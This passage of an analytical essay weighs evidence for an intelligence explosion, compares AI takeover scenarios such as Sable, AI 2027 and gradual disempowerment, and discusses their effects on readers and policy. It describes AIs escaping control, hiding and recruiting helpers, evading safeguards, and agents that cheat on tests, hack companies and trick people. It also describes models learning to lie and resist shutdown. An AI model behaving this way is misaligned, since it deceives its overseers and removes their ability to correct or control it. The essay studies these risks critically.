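The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom the economist Noah Smith quotes at length on the blog Noahpinion, makes the most ambitious case for an explosion. Patel argues that AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous mathematics problems in about three years because computers can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He thinks the same is true of AI research. An automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, without nights or weekends off, would do about 50 times as much work each week.

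The comparison with mathematics works for parts of AI research, such as making code run faster, but it is weaker for the most important decisions. Checking whether a new training method works on the largest models may take weeks and a great many chips, so having AI practise this thousands of times would be expensive. Small experiments sometimes predict the results of large ones, but Patel's argument depends on their doing so reliably.

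### What the sceptics dispute

The novelist and technology writer Ramez Naam asked "Where's the intelligence explosion?" in a guest post for Smith's blog in September. He argued that AI could automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in ability would bring a smaller gain in research speed, that faster progress would need exponentially more money and chips, and that the overall pace showed no sign of increasing. METR's report challenges the last claim but cannot refute it while most of the evidence is secret.

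In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* developed the first point with data from OpenAI and Google. Benchmarks consist of tasks a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. Influential forecasts predict that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that would take a person years, but at OpenAI agents still fail more than half the time at tasks of two to four hours. Naam also found that from June to October, the length of tasks that agents can complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

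The trend is somewhat different at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as the seven-month doubling that METR found on benchmarks between 2019 and 2024. Naam's 80% is still the more relevant standard for full automation, because an agent that usually fails needs a person to check its work. But an agent that rarely succeeds can be useful when its failures do little damage and are easy to spot.

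According to Smith's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each further step has cost more than the last. They estimate a model of the feedback loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

They are probably right about ideas, but almost everyone in the debate assumes that β is above zero. In the past, companies had to hire more people and buy more chips to keep up the pace. In an automated laboratory, each improvement would also enlarge the workforce, so rising costs in the past are compatible with runaway improvement later. The crucial unknown is whether λ would still be larger than β once experiments have to share a limited number of chips. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its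 mind about bottlenecks several times during the project and was not confident in that finding.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI research would transform the world quickly even if it did accelerate. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and from people adopting those products, which is slower still. Hospitals and factories can change only as fast as their staff, safety rules and equipment allow, so the economic effects would take decades. They compare AI with electricity, which factories took about 40 years to use well because they had to reorganise around it.

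This is a strong objection to forecasts of sudden economic growth outside the AI industry, but a much weaker one to forecasts of an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, where the people building the tool are also its first users and can adopt it the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone would give a system much power, and favour making society resilient to misuse and accidents. Their position will reassure readers less if they expect a superintelligence to hide, make money and recruit helpers, as Sable does, than if they expect it to remain a product that customers can decline.

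### Whether the answer should guide policy

Smith finds the debate interesting but doubts that it should guide policy. He thinks an explosion will happen if it is possible, because a complete halt is unrealistic and anything less would only postpone it. Halving the speed of progress might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He says AI safety research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began. But he also expects steady progress to make AI superhuman in most fields soon, even without an explosion, so it is unclear that an explosion would be more dangerous than what is already happening.

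A delay of a couple of years may matter more than Smith suggests. The plan in *AI 2040* needs a year or two to prepare its monitoring equipment, so a delay of that length could determine whether inspectors are in place. He also treats a slowdown as happening only before the explosion, but the speed limit in the joint paper would apply during it, when each month of delay would matter most. Smith could reply that rivals would cheat, which is the main difficulty with the proposal.

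The shape of the curve also matters for the balance of power. If capability doubles every year, a company six months ahead of its rival has an AI about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI 64 times as capable. Governments that could tolerate the first gap might try hard to prevent the second. Smith is right, though, that some precautions make sense either way, since a system that could design a pandemic would be dangerous however gradually its makers built it.

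### Measurements that would settle it

When METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced the paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* in July, they asked how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns the first question. If AI tools doubled the pace of research once and then stopped becoming more useful, progress would stay twice as fast but would not keep accelerating.

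Answering the second question will take time, because researchers need to see whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the percentage growth rate would be only about a third higher after nearly two years. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is far too wide to reveal a change that small, so a real runaway could look like steady progress for a while, though a much higher r would show up sooner.

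The most useful measure to track would be the computing power a company needs to train a model to a fixed level of ability. This is close to the A in the growth model, and it separates better methods from bigger budgets. Companies would have to report it along with the number of their researchers, the amount of AI labour and the chips they used for experiments. If chip supplies levelled off and efficiency gains kept accelerating, that would be strong evidence of a runaway. If the gains faded as soon as the spending did, Garicano and Imas would look right.

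In late November, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity is roughly how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it falls as training improves. The company's graph, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, shows little improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then a large improvement by GPT-6.2. But models clearly became much more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, mostly through later stages of training that perplexity doesn't capture. Companies also divide text into units differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, and Ord worries that the shape of the graph could be an artefact. A bigger training run can also lower perplexity, so the measure would be informative about self-improvement only if companies also disclosed how much computing power they used.

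To find out how much of the speed-up AI causes, a company could apply the design of METR's 2025 trial to whole research projects. It could randomly give some teams the newest agents and others last year's, then have outside experts judge the results without knowing which team produced them. The company would lose some speed for a few months but learn far more than from another poll. OpenAI could also test successive models on a fixed set of real research tasks, which would remove the doubt about what its researchers choose to delegate.

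None of this would help outsiders much if each company chose its own index and censored the results. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's analysis within weeks. Outsiders would learn more from the same measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI, taken over the same months and checked by the same auditors, than from a second account of figures they can't see. The companies are unlikely to volunteer those measurements, and the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic's.

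## What the cases share, and what a scenario can prove

The dispute over METR's and OpenAI's figures is about whether AI research speeds up once AI does it. Some post-singularity scenarios depend on that speedup, while others would be just as plausible without it.

| Text | Kind of text | Source of the machine's power | Relation to people | Claim it supports | Assumption that carries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
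| Good's 1965 paper | Argument | Designing better machines | Docile, Good hopes | People need make only one more invention | Gains in design ability do not shrink too fast |
| Vinge's 1993 essay | Argument | Superhuman minds of any origin | Nobody's tool | People cannot foresee what follows | Much better minds are incomprehensible |
| *Golem XIV* | Novel | Raising its own intelligence | Curious, then absent | A mind without human drives need not rule or serve | It can grow without taking what people need |
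| Culture novels | Novels | Minds that design better Minds | Caring | People can live well among superior machines | The first Minds cared about people |
| *Engines of Creation* | Illustrative story | Self-replication | None | An accident could destroy all life | Somebody can build a replicator that eats anything |
| Paperclip maximiser | Thought experiment | Superintelligence, however it arises | Indifferent | Great ability and a trivial goal can cause catastrophe | The machine pursues one goal without limit |
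| *Accelerando* | Novel | Trading better than people | Mostly indifferent | People can lose their place without a war | An economy can run without people |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Argument | Cheap labour that companies can copy | Indifferent as a system | Aligning each AI is not enough | Institutions serve people largely because they need them |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Illustrative story | More chips, then self-improvement | Indifferent and secretive | Whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it | Training produces strange goals that nobody corrects in time |
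| *AI 2027* | Scenario forecast | Automated AI research | Indifferent, or obedient to a few | People could lose control within years | AI greatly speeds up AI research |
| *AI 2040* | Plan | Automated research under a treaty | Supervised, then trusted | Governments can buy time | Inspectors can find nearly all the chips |

### What each case needs

*AI 2027* depends most on a fast takeoff, because its later dates follow from one. *AI 2040* needs at least the prospect of a fast takeoff, or its treaty would mostly delay useful technology. Sable improves slowly for much of its story, but the claim that nobody gets a second try is easier to believe if the final stretch of improvement is short. The paperclip argument does not depend on speed. A machine that took fifty years to surpass its makers could end up with the same goal, though they would have more time to notice. *Accelerando* spans three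 generations, and gradual disempowerment requires only that AI keep getting cheaper and better.

A fast takeoff would not determine what happens to people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects whoever first builds superintelligence to overpower everyone else. The "extinction" camp expects people to lose control of it, and the "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing order. The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about the speed of takeoff but disagree about whether the operators would stay in control. The same forecast can therefore lead one government to race to build superintelligence and another to seek a halt.

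The paperclip maximiser and Sable are most dangerous if they have no equals. Rivals might restrain them, although in *AI 2027* the American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other instead. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, needs many competitors. One system that controlled the whole economy could keep people comfortable if its goals favoured that, whereas a company that did so might lose customers to its competitors. Evidence that many companies will stay close to the frontier should therefore make us worry less about Sable and more about gradual disempowerment.

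Only grey goo requires machines that physically build copies of themselves. In *AI 2027*, robot factories affect how soon the AI can manage without people, but it escapes human control before then. Far more cases depend on copying software, including Hanson's emulated lawyers and the 200,000 copies of Agent-3. This is also the least disputed assumption, because companies already run many copies of their models.

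Gradual disempowerment could happen without a fast takeoff, a single dominant agent or self-replicating machines. It is therefore the most robust catastrophe in the table, though not necessarily the most likely, since AI would still have to replace nearly all human labour while governments failed to respond for years. The paperclip argument does not need a fast takeoff or replicators either, but equally powerful rivals would weaken it. Every case except grey goo requires machines that surpass people at most of the thinking or work that matters. The warnings in the eleven texts are therefore not independent, since ten of the outcomes would not happen if AI stalled at the level of a competent assistant.

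### What a story can do

A story can show that an outcome is conceivable. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that people could lose control only to an enemy, and *Accelerando* provides one. But a story doesn't show that the outcome is possible, just as being able to imagine Vinge's faster-than-light ships doesn't show that they could be built.

Writing a story can also expose a hidden assumption, because the writer has to decide what happens next. The people who turned Sable into a video had to decide whether it needed long-term memory, and found they could tell the story without it. Specific claims give critics something to check. If *AI 2027* had said only that AI would make research faster, nobody could have found that the speed-up in 2025 was 17% of the predicted level.

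None of this makes the depicted events more probable. Sable's alarm fails because Yudkowsky and Soares decided it would, so its failure is not evidence about real alarms. A reader may still be right to raise their estimate of the risk after learning from a story about a route to disaster they had overlooked. But they have to judge how likely that route is on other grounds, and they could have learned about it just as well from a one-sentence description.

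### Why detail persuades

A scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is likely. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole scenario comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even at 90% a step, it is only about 35%.

People tend not to feel this drop. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of that suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters thus rated the more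 detailed story more than three times as likely, though it could not happen without the suspension.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion than how likely both events are, and that this higher number pulls their answer up. People are more prone to the error when the events seem causally linked. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% picked the longer description. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, the share fell to 29%. A good scenario is a chain of causes, so readers are prone to this error when they judge how likely it is.

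One objection is that nobody in Istanbul saw both versions. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real danger. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, and the second group's was not necessarily too high. This is a fair defence of the second group, but it also means that people judge an outcome badly when nobody has suggested a cause. Forecasters can check themselves by estimating how likely the outcome is both with and without the story.

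The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such biases largely disappear when people think in frequencies rather than probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that judgements of frequency can be badly biased too. But they had also found that counting cases reduces the error, so the habit is still useful. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine a thousand worlds that start like ours and ask in how many the spies steal the model, then in how many of those the company discovers the misaligned AI, and so on.

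The same multiplication can mislead sceptics of AI scenarios. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six hurdles, gave him about an even chance at each and multiplied these chances to get roughly 2%. But a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. Similarly, an AI that has already escaped from one well-guarded laboratory is more likely than average to evade the next safeguard.

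### When many paths lead to one ending

Defenders of a detailed scenario often reply that its ending does not depend on its details. This can be true, because the probabilities of separate paths to the same ending add up. In the ten-step example, if five steps belong only to this story but something would always replace them, and every path to the ending needs the other five, the probability of the ending rises from 11% to 0.8⁵, or 33%. It can rise no further unless the shared steps become more likely. With only three shared steps, it would be 51%.

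In the Sable scenario, the unproved Riemann hypothesis and the pandemic are details of the story, while the AI's strange goals and the failure to correct them are steps shared with other scenarios. Defenders also have to consider how many paths lead to other outcomes, since these may far outnumber the paths to disaster.

Tversky and Kahneman give the reply some support. They warn that scenarios make people overrate the chance that a careful plan will succeed through a series of likely steps, and underrate the chance that it will fail in one of many individually unlikely ways. This is a reason to distrust the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which a few hundred researchers get everything right. But an AI's plan to take over the world is also a careful plan. If a small slip could reveal it, readers are probably overrating Sable's chances as well.

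### Fictional evidence and good stories

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky objected to people who began discussions of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. These people treated the films like historical cases, as if an AI had once started a nuclear war on a planet somewhat like Earth, even though they did not think the films were prophecies.

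Yudkowsky thinks borrowed stories do the most damage by stopping people from using their own imaginations. He also objects that stories do not use probability distributions. A forecaster can give a weapon a 30% chance of being a sword and a 20% chance of being a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose one. The story's many choices then get a short label, such as "The Matrix", and people discuss them as one idea. Yudkowsky calls the result a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the possibilities, so a person would need about 98 bits just to narrow the field to four candidates, including *The Matrix*. Someone who starts by asking whether the film will come true has singled out that scenario with almost none of this evidence.

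Yudkowsky admits to making the error himself. When somebody cited a character in *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence that brain implants would not make people much cleverer, he indignantly answered that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), had described a related "good-story bias". People get many of their ideas about the future from entertainment, so they probably overestimate the likelihood of outcomes that make good stories. Films rarely show humanity dying out with no warning and no successor, because this "wouldn't be much fun to watch". He recommends giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

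*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes further distortions. Film-makers like to give AI a body, which draws attention away from algorithms and networks. The most popular stories represent a narrow range of people, and nobody holds novelists accountable for misleading the public about the future.

Yudkowsky's own scenarios only partly escape his criticism. He and Soares say that the Sable story isn't a prediction and argue for its ending separately, so they don't commit the fallacy in its plain form. But the name Sable also stands for many details at once, and the story directs attention to a lone machine with a secret plan. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asked readers how many details their favourite futurist tacks on, and Sable does badly by that test. Even the 2007 essay contrasts the robot armies of films with a superintelligence "snapping nanotechnological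 fingers", which is another very specific picture and assumes a chemistry that many chemists doubt.

Bostrom does somewhat better, because his most famous example is deliberately silly and he never offered it as a forecast. But a world full of paperclips is also a very good story, which may be partly why it is famous. An essay published by IEET, a transhumanist institute, complains that the example starts from total annihilation, when a disaster that killed many people but not everyone would be much more likely. Avin borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for this habit of considering only the extremes.

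The 2002 paper also contains a detailed scenario, in which Bostrom asks the reader to suppose that a leading laboratory has an assembler, that replicators are much easier to build than defences, and that other laboratories can soon catch up. He concludes that responsible countries might have to use force against one that refused regulation. The argument avoids the conjunction fallacy because it is conditional, so each supposition limits when the conclusion applies. The danger is that a government will act on the conclusion and attack without checking whether the suppositions hold.

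It is also unclear whether correcting for good-story bias should raise or lower estimates of the total risk. Bostrom thought it might raise them, since quiet extinctions rarely appear in films. The correction would also give more weight to gradual disempowerment, which unfolds through undramatic changes in payroll taxes and market shares. But a consistent reader must also give more weight to the least dramatic future, in which AI is a useful technology that takes decades to spread.

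### Judging an idea by where it came from

The opposite error is to dismiss a claim because fiction made it first. Novelists have described submarines and trips to the Moon as well as time machines and invisible men, so an idea's appearance in a novel tells us almost nothing about whether it is true. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, reasonably says that science fiction can supply metaphors but not valid forecasts, but resembling science fiction does not make a forecast wrong. Grba's more direct and useful objection is that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* never explains how a superintelligent mind would emerge. Readers can check this, and the book does have a chapter on possible routes, though they may not find it convincing.

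A similar dispute concerns religion. Critics have long mocked the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to meet Christ. Stross and Cory Doctorow used the phrase as the title of a comic novel.

Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, makes the comparison seriously in *Apocalyptic AI*. Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one and expected to enter it in purified bodies. Geraci finds the same elements in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which the body learns slowly and dies, machines create a better world, and people enter it by uploading their minds. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes welcomed early factory robots and fewer people expected machines to carry them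 to a new world. This contrast is good evidence that culture affects which AI stories appeal to people.

The comparison fits Kurzweil well, since he promises immortality and has called his work a "spiritual quest". It fits much less well for the paperclip maximiser, a scenario with no judgment or salvation, and for *Gradual Disempowerment*, which has no paradise at the end. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, tries to cover warnings as well as promises with a looser template of six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. The AI researcher who solves alignment takes the role of the divine rescuer. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as evidence of old fears.

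That conclusion does not follow, because a belief's origin does not settle its truth. August Kekulé said he got the idea of the ring-shaped benzene molecule from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and other chemists still had to test the idea in the laboratory. Thelot's own examples include scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second, so the template would also fit an accurate warning from astronomers. A government would be wrong to ignore that warning because the astronomers sounded like prophets.

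The better version of the religious critique rests on the failure of past predictions. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses. In the 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci writes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true and that the religious parallels "call into question the likelihood" of godlike machines. Past failures are a good reason to distrust visions and readings of scripture, but they are weaker evidence about forecasts made by other methods. The list also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to add it.

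Geraci grants that charts of technological progress are more promising than somebody's dream. He still thought Moravec's future looked little closer in 2018 than in the 1980s, and doubted that automatic email replies would lead to it. He was probably right about uploading, which still looks remote. His email example is less convincing now, because by 2026 AI was doing a good deal of AI research. The religious critique is strongest against beliefs with little other support, such as a writer's belief that immortality will arrive in the writer's own lifetime.

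### Scenarios as rehearsal

A scenario can be useful to planners even if its probability is low or unknown. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell described a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices rose sharply. When this happened in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about how to respond. This is the best-known success of scenario planning, though one success picked from many exercises doesn't prove that the method usually works.

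Planners normally write several scenarios and test the same decision in each. Suppose a government is considering a register of all large collections of AI chips. If AI research is about to accelerate out of control, the register could make a treaty possible. If AI gradually displaces workers, the register would do little for them and might give the state too much power. If progress stalls, it would waste a modest amount of money. Training independent auditors would be useful in all of these futures, so the government can start on that without deciding which future is most likely. It could also set up the register, but with legal limits on its use.

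In role-play, participants make choices that the author has not scripted. Avin considers workshops, scenarios and role-play perhaps the most promising tools for exploring AI's future, provided that they are realistic and use data. His survey led to a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising. In such a game, one team might plan a pause and find that another team treats it as a chance to get ahead. Players can learn a lot about how they would react to an intelligence explosion, but nothing about whether one will happen, because the designers decided whether the game would include one when they wrote the rules.

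Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on events that would make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. This would stop planners from treating one story as settled, but they would have to define the triggers carefully. Otherwise, a government would end up arguing about whether one had been met. For example, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, which is not the same as automating 46% of research.

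## Effects on readers, policy and AI models

A scenario can change what people believe and what governments do even if it proves nothing. It might also change how AI systems behave, because companies train AI on published text. Researchers have tested the effects on the public and on AI models in experiments, but the evidence about governments is mostly what politicians and company staff have said about their own reasons.

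### Whether stories frighten people

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four recurring hopes about intelligent machines, each with a matching fear. People hope for very long lives but fear losing their humanity to get them. They hope to stop working but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then lose interest in one another. They hope machines will defeat their enemies but fear that the machines will rebel. *Accelerando* is mostly about the fear of becoming useless, and the *Terminator* films are about the fear of rebellion. The paperclip maximiser fits the list badly because it is not hostile to its makers.

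In a survey of British adults, Cave, Dihal and a colleague found that only two of these eight ideas, longer lives and easier lives, excited more people than they worried. This doesn't show that stories caused the worry, since people can fear losing a job without having read fiction about it. In a 2018 study by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, people who had watched more films about frightening armed robots were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but the films may not be the cause, because keen viewers may differ from other people in many ways.

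Readers can also come away with a stronger claim than the text makes. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) says that both *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assert that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But *AI 2027* has an ending in which most people live well, and its authors' median forecasts were later than 2027. If an academic critic can miss this, casual readers probably do too. Some readers similarly took Stross's *Accelerando* for a creed.

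### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that companies trying to build all-purpose AI use the language of safety to escape accountability, while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Grba adds that the technology industry helps fund the study of existential risk, and that institutes sympathetic to the industry help spread its speculations. A 2023 *Nature* editorial asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said, more mildly, that the vivid stories in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but do not make it the greatest risk.

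Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

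The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% of the scale's range. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and people considered those harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. With 69 hypotheses registered in advance, a few striking results would be likely by chance alone.

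The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. But Gebru, Torres and Grba worry mainly about institutions. A minister has limited staff and a charity has a limited budget, so staff assigned to one danger or money spent on it aren't available for another, even if everyone involved cares about both. Reading five headlines in one sitting also differs from following the news for years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems, which is about as much as the data support.

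*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, notes that extinction was being discussed in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by 2023. That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered discrimination and the treatment of workers as well as dangerous capabilities. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also deals largely with present uses such as hiring and policing. Policymakers evidently still addressed present harms amid the talk of extinction, though nobody can say how much stronger these measures would have been without it.

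It is harder to test whether such futures serve the industry. In May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A company may gain prestige from warning that its product could be that powerful. But the companies' opponents can use the same warning, as Sanders and Casar did when they argued for a ban on the product the companies most want to build.

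Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups that campaign or advise on AI policy, say that messages about existential risk have not led to sustained public action. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about losing work, damaged relationships or mental health. This agrees with the ratings Hoes and Gilardi collected. It also suggests that a story like *Accelerando*, in which a family goes bankrupt, might move people more than one in which everybody dies, though neither team tested novels. Both studies came before the Hugging Face attack, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

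### What persuaded the politicians

The best-documented powerful reader of a scenario is Vice President JD Vance. On 15 May 2025 the New York Times published Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, in which the columnist Ross Douthat questioned Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*. Early in the interview, Douthat asked when Skynet, the malicious computer in the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational, although *AI 2027* is about an indifferent machine.

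Later that month Vance told Douthat that he was worried and had read Kokotajlo's work. Mowshowitz's *AI #117* concluded that people should write their essays because someone like Vance might read them. But when Douthat asked whether the United States could pause, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. A close race with China is also a large part of *AI 2027*, so the scenario may have strengthened both his worry and his reason for not stopping. No one has traced a change of policy to his reading. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* notes that Douthat also asked about the downsides of AI apart from existential risk.

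State lawmakers have given incidents as their reason for regulating advanced AI. On 3 September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly. They cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and called these a "warning shot". The incidents cannot have persuaded these lawmakers, who were already sponsoring such laws. But they gave the sponsors a much better argument to use on colleagues, who no longer had to imagine an AI escaping from a test.

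### Pacing the Frontier

At the end of July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which is reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

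About 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter, and nearly 10% at Anthropic, according to a rough count based on LinkedIn. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

The letter mentions no scenario or incident, but its supporters gave various reasons for backing it. Anthropic cited research on recursive self-improvement that it had published the month before. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI cited the many experts who considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. Another OpenAI employee wrote that recent events had shown alignment needed more resources than people had thought. Mowshowitz had opposed making companies slow down until he learned of the Hugging Face attack, then thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum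 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the growing support for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability.

The government had also begun to interfere with releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune suggests this may be why the letter is so carefully worded.

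The letter says society may need time to "address emerging risks". Nate Soares suspected that readers would take this to mean AI models breaking out of secure systems, while signatories had in mind AIs that improve themselves, design new technology and run factories that build more factories until they cover the continents. If he is right, the signatories' fears came from an older story, and the measurements and the attack explain why they signed in July. A chart showing that AI writes more of a company's code is alarming mainly to someone who already knows Good's argument that AI self-improvement could run away.

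Company leaders continued to mix these kinds of evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. The comparison makes the mismatch in speed between AI and institutions memorable, but the argument for urgency doesn't depend on it. That argument is based on AI's progress over four years, from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

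Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. It says the Hugging Face attack made such fears concrete. It also describes an essay by Pachocki's colleague Dean Ball about "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power, much as Sable does. Ball used the scenario to suggest what might follow from incidents that had already happened.

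In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to admit outside evaluators, for the industry to coordinate and then for countries to cooperate. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". That is an empirical claim, and five days later Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research AI was leading. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Amodei's commitment to admit evaluators.

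President Trump was not persuaded to slow AI development. By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and later that month he said the country would not be putting on the brakes. He did not dispute the measurements or the scenarios in these remarks. On 29 September he nevertheless signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. The incidents and measurements may have made some oversight easier to accept.

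In November a measurement, METR's report on Anthropic, had a clearer effect, though on people who were already worried. Mother Jones found afterwards that warnings that were once about a decade ahead were now about the next few years, and that some formerly more sceptical observers had partly changed their minds. Paul Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones points out that this is a small circle, and that Christiano and Cotra are married. Agreement among these experts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

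A forecast about society can also help bring about what it describes. Jedlička compares this with economic models that shape the markets they are meant to describe. If officials read *AI 2027* and conclude that China will race, they may race too and make the forecast come true. If it instead persuades them to sign a treaty, the forecast will turn out wrong. It is therefore difficult to judge a warning only by whether it comes true.

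### How a model might learn to play the villain

AI models may fulfil prophecies more directly. To predict text well, a language model has to learn how different characters usually behave, and its developers then have it act as an AI assistant. If most of the AIs in its training text lie to their makers and resist being switched off, the model may predict that an AI assistant would do the same, and so behave that way itself. Alex Turner, who had worked on the power-seeking theorems, described this worry in a March 2025 essay on "self-fulfilling misalignment".

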